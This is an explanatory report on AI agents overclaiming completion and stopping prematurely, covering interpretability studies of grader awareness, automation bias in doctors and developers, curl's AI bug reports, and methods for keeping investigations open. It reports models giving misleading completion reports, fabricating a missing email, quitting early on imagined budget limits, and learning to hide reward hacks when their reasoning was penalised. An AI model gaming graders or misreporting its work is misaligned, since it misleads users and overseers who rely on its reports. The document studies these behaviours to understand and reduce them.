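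The forecasts run until April 2027. Claude Opus 5 still produced misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, while Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than its predecessors on false claims of completion. Neither result confirms or refutes the forecasts, which concern tasks as difficult for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the old ones. A model could do much better on a fixed test and still behave the same way at the limit of its abilities.

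### What a model represents about its grader

Anthropic has looked inside a model for part of what Greenblatt describes. While training Claude Mythos 5, it noticed signs of *grader awareness*, meaning that the model seemed to consider how its work would be scored. Anthropic studied these signs in coding tasks, using a version of the model that differed from the released one, and warns that the differences could significantly affect the results.

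The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. Researchers picked 50 random points in each session's text, translated the activations there, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions referred to grading. The descriptions can contain made-up details. Anthropic treats a description as a sign that the model is associating its situation with a concept, not as proof that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

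Anthropic sorted its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the grader. In the riskier tasks, where exploitation was easier, the grader was itself a model. Most of the awareness that the model being trained had of the grader amounted to representing that it existed. In some cases, almost all of them in the riskier tasks, the translation tool's descriptions suggested that the model was adjusting its actions to satisfy the grader. Awareness in the riskier tasks increased during training. A separate measurement of the activations, made without the translation tool, also distinguished these tasks.

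A correlation like this can't show that awareness affects behaviour, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It suppressed the model's representation of a grader using *steering*, which means altering the model's internal activations as it works. Anthropic then counted how often the model, in its messages to the user, flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. All three habits became less common. The model's reward also fell, which suggests the grader had been rewarding them.

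This supports one step in Greenblatt's argument. Training rewarded ways of presenting work, and those habits of presentation depended partly on the model's representation of a grader. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions and left their content much the same, although Anthropic did not measure this precisely.

The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that training rewards overclaiming. Anthropic did not count false reports of success, and not all the habits made the model sound surer of itself, since flagging a decision as a judgement call is hedging. Training with a grader that rewards hedges on minor decisions could lead to reports that look careful but omit a failed test, which would fit Greenblatt's observations. It could also lead to reports that are slightly too cautious but otherwise accurate. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

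One session comes closer to overclaiming. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished solution. The instructions did not forbid looking at it, and the agent used it to choose a name. In its visible reasoning, the agent justified the name as sensible engineering, and its final report did not mention the solution. The translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. But this is a single case that Anthropic selected, and the most revealing evidence comes from a tool that can hallucinate.

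Anthropic found little grader awareness when employees used the model for real work. It also rewrote some training tasks to look more like ordinary use. The three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the training tasks must also have encouraged the habits.

### Pressure to finish

Training can also reward stopping early. Suppose an agent has a repair with a 50% chance of satisfying the grader, and more testing would raise this to 80%. If continuing carries a 40% chance of reaching the session's length limit and scoring nothing, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from stopping. If the agent still stops early when working for a user whose session has no such limit, its chance of success is 50% instead of 80%. These numbers are invented, but Greenblatt suspects that something like this happened.

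Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window was full. Agents can usually continue past that point by *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. He suggests that some training sessions handled compaction badly or not at all, or penalised length, making it risky to continue. Opus 4.6 tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its limit of a million, so avoiding the context limit would explain its timing less well than Opus 4.5's.

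In one session that Anthropic examined, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively for a survey and to take its time. The model ran one search, said there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The translated activations for its last message referred to an exhausted token budget, but a counter in the session showed that it had 2.43 million tokens left.

In another session, the model spent a long time making a program run faster. Its messages never mentioned tiredness, but the descriptions of its activations repeatedly did. At one point they mentioned a growing risk of errors from tiredness, and when the model decided to stop, they referred to "diminishing returns and visual fatigue".

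A language model has no eyes that could get tired, so the phrase may come from human writing the model was trained on, or from the translation tool, which is also trained to produce ordinary English. Anthropic's warning about hallucination applies to both sessions. The sessions are evidence that the model associated stopping with scarcity or fatigue, but they can't establish that either one caused it to stop or that training taught the association.

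If the model stopped because it imagined a shortage, that mistake directly caused premature closure. The user asked for an exhaustive search but received a confident negative result after one query, and the report did not indicate why the search had ended.

### A penalty that taught silence

Penalising bad behaviour can make a model hide it. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning.

 

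Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how *reward hacking* changed over the course of training. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with it became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

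The 61% figure measures the drop in vocabulary, not in the number of hacks the model openly discussed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, after the 26% increase, 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first group and 80 of the second, a fall of only 10%, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. It may have mentioned many hacks more briefly or in different words, which could explain the larger drop in vocabulary.

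In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, although it comes from one pair of small runs.

In Google's experiment, the penalty applied to the model's reasoning, not its final reports. A grader that marks down reports for admitting a skipped test could have the same effect, because an agent can avoid the lower score by leaving out the admission, which takes less work than running the test. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test it.

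### Reflex, goal, imitation or inability

Even if training does reward overclaiming, researchers disagree about what the model learns from it. It might learn a habit, such as ending every session with a list of successes, and repeat it whether or not it helps. Or it might learn to predict what a grader will reward and produce that. Overclaiming could also have causes other than reward, since a model might be imitating the way people write or might have missed the errors in its report.

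These explanations make different predictions, which an experiment could test.

| Explanation | If the agent learns that the grader will read the full transcript | If a user asks whether it really finished |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reflex | It overclaims about as often | It often admits the gap |
| Pursuit of reward | It overclaims less | Its answer depends on what it expects to be rewarded |
| Imitation of human writing | It changes little | It answers as a person in its position might |
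| Plain inability | It changes little | It repeats the error |

Inability explains some false reports well. An agent may have no record that its subagents skipped a file, and the patch reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could barely tell good patches from bad ones. But inability is a poor explanation for the asynchronous conversion, because the agent gave the right answer as soon as Greenblatt asked. It also doesn't explain why agents on OverclaimBench left files unread, since every collection of files fitted in their context windows.

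Internal signs also suggest that a model can represent a statement as false while making it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 described an image in detail even though a placeholder had replaced it. Translations of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication. These translations need to be interpreted cautiously, but this looks more like a failure to report what the model knew than a lack of knowledge.

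Imitation can produce confident errors before reinforcement learning begins. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to match human text will make mistakes even if the text contains none. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The excuses about time constraints also likely come from human writing. People who write up a repair seldom give a probability that it worked.

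But imitation can't easily explain changes that appear during reinforcement learning. Grader awareness increased during Anthropic's training, unmentioned hacks increased during Google's run, and all-or-nothing rewards made models less well calibrated. None of these findings directly measures false final reports, but together they make it likely that reward has some influence.

Whether this behaviour is a reflex or an attempt to earn reward is harder to determine. Greenblatt explicitly told his agents to work thoroughly and not stop early, but they still did. An agent trying to please its user should have adapted, which suggests a reflex. But the agents may have been trying to please a grader they had learned to expect in training, and given it priority over Greenblatt. Agents showed little awareness of graders during real work, which counts against this explanation, at least in the sessions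 Anthropic examined.

This behaviour can be reduced, however. In another test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to do tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The model should have reported the problem, but it sometimes wrote the missing email itself and sent it. Instructions that discouraged such workarounds made them less common. But Greenblatt notes that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when its instructions clearly told it not to.

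The same model could have both reflexes and some ability to pursue reward, with the task determining which one matters. If an agent overclaims because it predicts that a grader will reward it, a user may get a more honest report by saying that admitting gaps is welcome, but this may change very little if the overclaiming is a habit.

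## How confident reports change human checking

A false report does most of its harm when somebody acts on it without checking. Checking every report prevents that harm but uses up much of the time the agent saved, so users have to choose which ones to check. Yang and colleagues note that developers who hand off a task often rely on the agent's summary to decide what to review, accept or investigate. If the agent sounds equally sure about everything, the summary doesn't help them decide what to check.

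### When a check is worth making

Let *p* be the chance that a report is wrong, *L* the hours lost if nobody catches the error, and *c* the hours a check takes. Skipping the check costs *p* × *L* on average and making it costs *c*, so the check is worth making when

*p* > *c* / *L*

If a check takes one hour and an uncaught error wastes ten, the user should check any report with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

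Suppose a hypothetical agent delivers 100 reports, and 30 of them are wrong. An honest agent marks 40 reports as doubtful and 60 as solid. Of these, 27 of the doubtful reports (67.5%) and 3 of the solid ones (5%) are wrong.

| What the user checks | Hours spent checking | Hours lost to uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| All 100 reports | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The 40 doubtful reports | 40 | 30 | 70 |

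Checking only the doubtful reports is cheapest, even though three errors get through.

If the agent instead writes "verified" on all 100 reports, the user can't pick out the 40. A user who knows that 30% of the agent's reports are wrong should check everything, which takes 100 hours. A user who thinks every report is as reliable as the solid ones will check nothing and lose 300 hours. Uniform confidence therefore adds 30 hours for the sceptical user and 230 for the trusting one.

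The agent doesn't need accurate probabilities to provide the saving. It needs good discrimination, which many agents lack when they judge finished repairs.

The model also assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 20%. The total time is then 250 hours for checking everything, 205 for checking the doubtful reports, and still 300 for checking nothing. So a persuasive report can do damage even after the user decides to check it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators examined the answers, but training the language model had made the wrong ones harder for them to reject.

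### What people do with "I'm not sure"

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on different ways of expressing uncertainty in a model's answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

Hedging every answer would be no more informative than marking every answer "verified". It would be safer, because it would push the user towards checking everything instead of nothing, but hedges save the user work only when they are limited to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

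Villavicencio and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 Americans who had university degrees and no medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the individual words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

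| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score per reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people more likely to reject a wrong answer. Shading the words raised their overall rate of agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

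Participants who saw a score for each step checked less often but more selectively. They followed links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One participant said that the tool had already summarised everything important, which suggests some complacency, but participants who saw the scores searched on 34% of the questions where the model was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right. People who saw no scores showed no significant difference in searching between right and wrong answers.

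So the step scores may have helped people target their checks, which is the right strategy under the model above. But any benefit was small, because people finished no sooner and still accepted half of the wrong answers.

Inaccurate scores probably limited how much any display could help, because showing a score in more detail doesn't make it more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept scores that were too high on wrong answers, since models often produce such scores in practice.

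People can also find a wrong answer more convincing than a right one. In another experiment by Sunnie Kim's group, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They were also more confident when the answer was wrong, and spent about 53 seconds on wrong answers compared with 63 on right ones.

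The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and they warn that this probably explains the result. The result shouldn't hold for easy questions, but it may well occur in debugging, where the wrong cause an agent reports is often the one an engineer would have guessed, such as a memory problem when memory use is high.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers use the term *automation bias* for accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

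On those 12, the least experienced radiologists classified 20% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 80% when the suggestion was right. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how any real product performs.

More recently, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a working system with 46 doctors, nearly all qualified dermatologists. Each doctor was asked 16 questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from a program that searched the medical literature and cited its sources. The program ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the program's answer and could change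 their own.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the program clearly helped on average. When the doctors were wrong and the program was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. They did not follow it blindly, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

Much of the difference came from how doctors read the citations. When the program was wrong, doctors who saw no support for its answer in the citations kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

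It was reasonable to use citations as a guide. For questions that three doctors rated, the program was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. With the 10% threshold from the example, a doctor should accept the supported answers and check the rest. But four-fifths of the answers had support, so by these figures the doctor would accept about 11 of the 24 wrong answers, nearly half.

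Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so cause and effect may be partly reversed. A doctor who was already wavering might have been more inclined to see support. The comparison that matters most for safety also rests on only 48 decisions.

Explanations have a mixed record as a safeguard against wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice left people less accurate than no advice.

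The same review reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. This can be rational. If a check takes four hours instead of one, the threshold for checking in the example rises from 10% to 40%, so a user should accept without checking a report that has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. Many of the physicians with access must have overlooked or rejected good advice, or never asked for it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses,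 but doctors working with it were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

The laboratory results don't prove that doctors copy AI in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who hadn't. A classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not test what happened when the assessment was wrong, which is when automation bias matters, so it provides little evidence about that bias.

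### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

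The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

The developers were far too optimistic about how much the tool was helping them overall, even though they were sceptical about individual pieces of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to what they kept. Someone can check every line carefully without noticing how much time the checking takes.

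Checking doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Screen recordings showed that reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI, or roughly 11 of those 119 minutes. Without that work, 108 minutes would remain. The developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and they may have had little to gain from AI because they knew their projects so well.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

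METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks for which the study banned AI. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how today's tools affect speed. The gap between perceived and measured speed may last longer, but the second study doesn't settle that either.

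METR also tested whether a passing grade is a good reason to skip review. It asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) to review 296 agent-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Most of the patches had passed the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

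The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. That figure allows for inconsistency in their reviews. When they reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without knowing who wrote them, they accepted only 68%.

The maintainers knew that the patches had passed a test-based grader but still found faults. Knowing this may have had little effect because they were experts reviewing code for a project they maintain. Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others only fell short of the project's style standards, so not every rejected patch was a false success. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments.

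If half of the passing patches need more work, a review is worth doing whenever an unnoticed fault would cost more than twice as much as the review. But the 68% is a reason for caution about rechecking everything, because reviewers also make mistakes, and a strict one will send back some work that was good enough.

Company data suggest that the burden is shifting to reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites figures from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. There was no comparison group, so other changes at those companies could have contributed. Even once caught, each false claim in Yang and colleagues' sample took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of agent time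 to sort out.

### What false alarms cost curl

When one person saves time by using an agent, someone else may have to check its work. The clearest example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs inside many other products. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small team has to find out whether the report is true. Some of the team have only a few hours a week for the project.

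Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were what he called "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. At that rate, the team had to spend 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability reported.

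Senders had a reason to exaggerate. The project paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In a 2026 talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg said this was why every report arrived labelled critical. A report with a 5% chance of earning the lowest reward was worth $25 to its sender on average. The sender could have an AI model write it in minutes and was not charged for the hours the team spent on it.

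Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users opened new accounts. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project ended the rewards on 1 February.

The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg declared the slop problem over. Nearly every report now involved AI, but 15% to 16% were genuine vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI, and many more of the rest described some real bug. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but the models had also improved, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

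The team's workload grew even as the reports improved. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that by May more than one report was arriving every day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each report still took as long as in 2025, the team needed a third as many hours for each real vulnerability, but its weekly load had risen from 3–24 hours to about 10–84. Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

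In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg estimates that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its rewards programme had found from 2019 to July 2025.

Luna Tong at Anthropic reported one of the most serious flaws in years, which she found with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security problems. The flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg's security posts, including *Scrutinize our assessments*, praise the report and its ready-made setup for reproducing the flaw. The team confirmed the problem within hours. A maintainer whose experience in 2025 had taught them to ignore AI reports would have missed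 it.

In November, the same service sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real problem. But 41 also claimed more than the team confirmed: the 40 that were not vulnerabilities, and one that the scanner rated medium and the team rated low. The one completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. The scanner also made modest claims about severity, rating 44 of the 45 reports low.

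Smaller batches had shown the same pattern. The security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, reported 22 issues from a week of scrutiny, and the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

Overstating the severity of a real bug still creates extra work. An ordinary bug can wait, but several people must assess a possible vulnerability, and a confirmed one requires a public advisory and a response from everyone who distributes the software. According to Stenberg, reporters almost never understate a problem. When nearly every report is labeled a vulnerability, the label doesn't help the team decide what to read first.

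How a report is written changes how much work it takes to check. Stenberg complains that AI reports are far too long, even when the issue is simple. He asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, along with a script that triggers the flaw. Without the script, the team has to write one itself.

Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to post all but the most serious reports on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, which is another burden on people who never used the AI tool.

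### Whether repeated errors teach people to check

The evidence is thin, but it gives little reason to think that users reliably learn from being misled. Developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

Many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they checked answers because AI had misled them before. As a group, participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Their experience with past errors had not made them good at spotting new ones, though the questions were hard and some people answered incorrectly even after searching the web carefully.

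Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions first, so their experiment may show how quickly radiologists come to trust the suggestions. Starting with ten wrong ones would test whether they lose trust as quickly.

People get feedback mainly on the reports they check, which makes it hard to learn how far to trust an agent. Those who accept everything find out only about errors that later cause visible trouble, and may blame those on something else, while those who reject everything never discover how often the agent was right. A few random checks would correct either mistake. If 30% of an agent's reports are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong report 97% of the time.

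The curl team had this feedback because it checked whether each report was true. It lost patience with AI reports in 2025, when few were true, and changed its mind within weeks when they improved. Few users keep a similar record of how often their own agents are right.

A user with a perfect record of an agent's past accuracy can learn that 30 of every 100 reports will be wrong. But if all 100 are marked "verified", the user can't tell which 30 and will check them all, which takes 100 hours. If the agent had reported its doubts, checking would have taken 70 hours.

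## Methods that keep searches open and reports accurate

Developers can counter premature closure and overclaiming during the agent's search, before anyone accepts its report, and while training the model. Most of the methods tested so far are used during the search.

### Questions that could prove the leading cause wrong

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes the Solution Investigator Agent, which diagnoses faulty equipment by questioning the equipment's owner. The agent has three roles, each a separate call to a language model, and ordinary software keeps the records.

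An interviewer asks the user one question at a time and proposes a diagnosis. An investigator starts again from the user's original description, lists possible causes with a weight for each, and adjusts the weights as it works through the user's answers. A critic tries to disprove the cause that currently has the most weight by naming something the user might have noticed that would count against it.

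Marozzo and Liò use the example of a water pump that sometimes fails to start. Suppose the interviewer blames the pressure switch and the investigator blames a worn starting capacitor, a part that helps the motor start turning. The critic then asks whether the motor hums or stays silent during a failed start. A hum suggests the motor has power, which counts against the switch.

Even if both diagnoses now agree on the capacitor, the system keeps asking questions while a rival explanation, such as a mechanical jam, remains unchallenged. It stops when no such rival or useful question remains, or after 20 questions, regardless of confidence. The interviewer's diagnosis then stands unless the investigator cites an observation that favours another cause and a separate check confirms the citation.

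The software also limits the effect of each answer, so that no cause's weight can more than double relative to another's. In the checkout example, a full connection queue was 9.5 times as likely with an exhausted pool as with a memory leak. With this limit, the finding would raise the weight of the exhausted pool from 20% to only 34%, and the leak would still lead with 47%. The limit protects the search from a single misread answer, but it also discards much of the evidence from a decisive test.

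Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from internet forums. Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated each problem, played the user, and graded each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the solution reported in the forum. When it played the user, it was not given that solution.

| Method | Average score | Causes considered | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
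| Answer at once | 67.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Ask up to five questions, then answer | 72.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 61.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| Solution Investigator Agent | 79.2 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The agent asked only slightly more questions than the five-question method, so its better results probably came from asking better questions or using the answers better. Tree of Thoughts, an established method that explores several lines of reasoning, considered far more causes than any other method but did worse than answering immediately.

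The agent still had trouble choosing among the causes it listed. The average would have been 89.2 if someone who knew the solution had picked the best cause from the list each time. The medical students who wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another had the same difficulty.

Removing the critic's challenges to the leading cause lowered the score to 74.0, while removing the weight updates lowered it only to 78.5. The confidence intervals for the agent and its closest competitor overlap, but the agent also beat that competitor by 6.2 and 7.7 points when other models did the investigating.

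Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to ten cases, and the agent adopted it in two. The system also asks only about things the user may already have noticed, so it can't settle a case that needs a new measurement.

### Checks before the first query and before the verdict

DIAGGUARD is an add-on for agents that investigate cloud faults. Lu and colleagues designed it around the errors they had catalogued in failed investigations. It has two parts. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the data that exists before the agent makes its first query, so that it doesn't overlook a whole class of machines. The Verifier has the agent audit its approach before starting, then reconcile its draft answer with the evidence it has gathered.

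In the incident where an agent blamed a noisy advertising service, the same agent with DIAGGUARD went on to examine the storage machines and found the faulty one.

DIAGGUARD raised accuracy in all fourteen configurations that Lu and colleagues tried. Twelve were tested on a set of only 57 incidents, where gains ranged from 3.5 percentage points (two more correct answers) to 35.1 (twenty more), with a median of 10.5. The framework with the largest gain had been right 3.5% of the time without DIAGGUARD. The other two configurations were tested on 400 incidents and gained 6.5 and 9.0 points, which are better guides to what a reasonably capable agent might gain.

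With the add-on, agents working on the 57 incidents abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 4.7% of runs, down from 15.1%. They failed to test a claimed link between two services in 44.7%, down from 57.3%. But they misinterpreted telemetry about as often as before, in 13.6% of runs compared with 11.8%. Kim and colleagues had found the same when they made an agent look at data it had ignored. It seems easier to get an agent to collect evidence than to interpret it correctly.

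### Letting an early conclusion change

An agent sometimes has good grounds for a wrong early conclusion. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database that runs out of memory during a flash sale. An operator who looked only at the database would restart it, and the memory would fill again. The cause was extra traffic that entered at the shop's front end and grew at each service on the way to the database.

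The Explanations over Graphs system divides the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software holds a map of which services depend on which and selects the next one to examine. The model examines one service at a time and labels it as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or undecided. Whenever a label changes, the software adds the change to the neighbouring services' records and has the model re-examine those services. In one example, the model first labels the database as the origin, then relabels it as a symptom after finding a rise in incoming requests.

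Jha and colleagues ran the system three times on each of 35 incidents and counted a cause only if it appeared in most runs. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed causes and false ones. With GPT-5.1, an ordinary agent scored 8.6 and the new system 86.1. With Gemini 3 Flash, the scores were 74.3 and 92.1.

The published average improvement is sevenfold, but this depends on two models that did very badly as ordinary agents. Gemini 3 Flash, which did best as an ordinary agent, improved only 1.2-fold.

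Most of the gain came from the software's systematic route through the services. With GPT-5.1, that route alone found 83% of the causes in most runs, and also revising earlier labels raised this to 89%. Weaker models benefited more from revision.

Jha and colleagues also described the whole procedure to ordinary agents and left them to follow it themselves. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of causes found in most runs fell from 74% to zero, so we can't assume that written instructions work as well as software that enforces them. The drawback is that the software needs a map of the system, although it can add missing connections when the model finds them.

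### Testing the reporter's theory separately

Volvo Autonomous Solutions operates driverless trucks in mines and quarries. When a truck has a problem, the person who files the ticket often adds a theory about the cause. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, wanted to use these theories without basing the whole investigation on them.

The system first rewrites the ticket to contain only the symptoms. Four analysts, each a separate agent session with its own method, work from this neutral version and a shared timeline of the truck's recording. A fifth analyst sees the reporter's theory and must look for evidence for and against it. The system then merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, placing a hypothesis higher if several analysts reached it independently.

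On twelve past incidents, the system named a faulty file in its top three hypotheses in ten cases, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model and tools. That difference could easily be due to chance. Two of the company's engineers also compared the explanations with the known fixes. One accepted a top-three explanation in nine cases and the other in four, so the number of correct diagnoses is uncertain.

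In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The software searched for dangerous ground only below a certain speed. When the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software missed the edge. The person who reported the problem had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control.

All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. In the new system, one analyst that had never seen the theory found the real fault. Both engineers accepted its explanation, but the system ranked that explanation third because no other analyst had found the fault. A user who read only the top hypothesis would have missed it.

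Agreement between analysts usually helped. In eight of the nine cases where an engineer accepted a hypothesis, several analysts had proposed the highest-ranked accepted one. But agreement is strong evidence only if the analysts tend to make different mistakes. These ran on the same model and read the same timeline, so an omission in the timeline could mislead all of them. Seegers and colleagues suggest testing the hypotheses in simulation, which could provide evidence for a correct hypothesis that only one analyst proposed.

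In another case, only the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory found an explanation that both engineers rated fully correct. The analysts would have missed this explanation if theories had simply been deleted from tickets.

### Estimating confidence from the whole run

After an agent finishes, a user needs to know how far to trust the result. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, described in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), estimates this without asking the agent. The method takes the probabilities the model gave to each token it wrote and reduces them to 48 numbers, including the model's certainty at its first and last steps, how much that certainty varied within a step, and how it changed between steps.

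A simple formula then converts the numbers into an estimated chance of success:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

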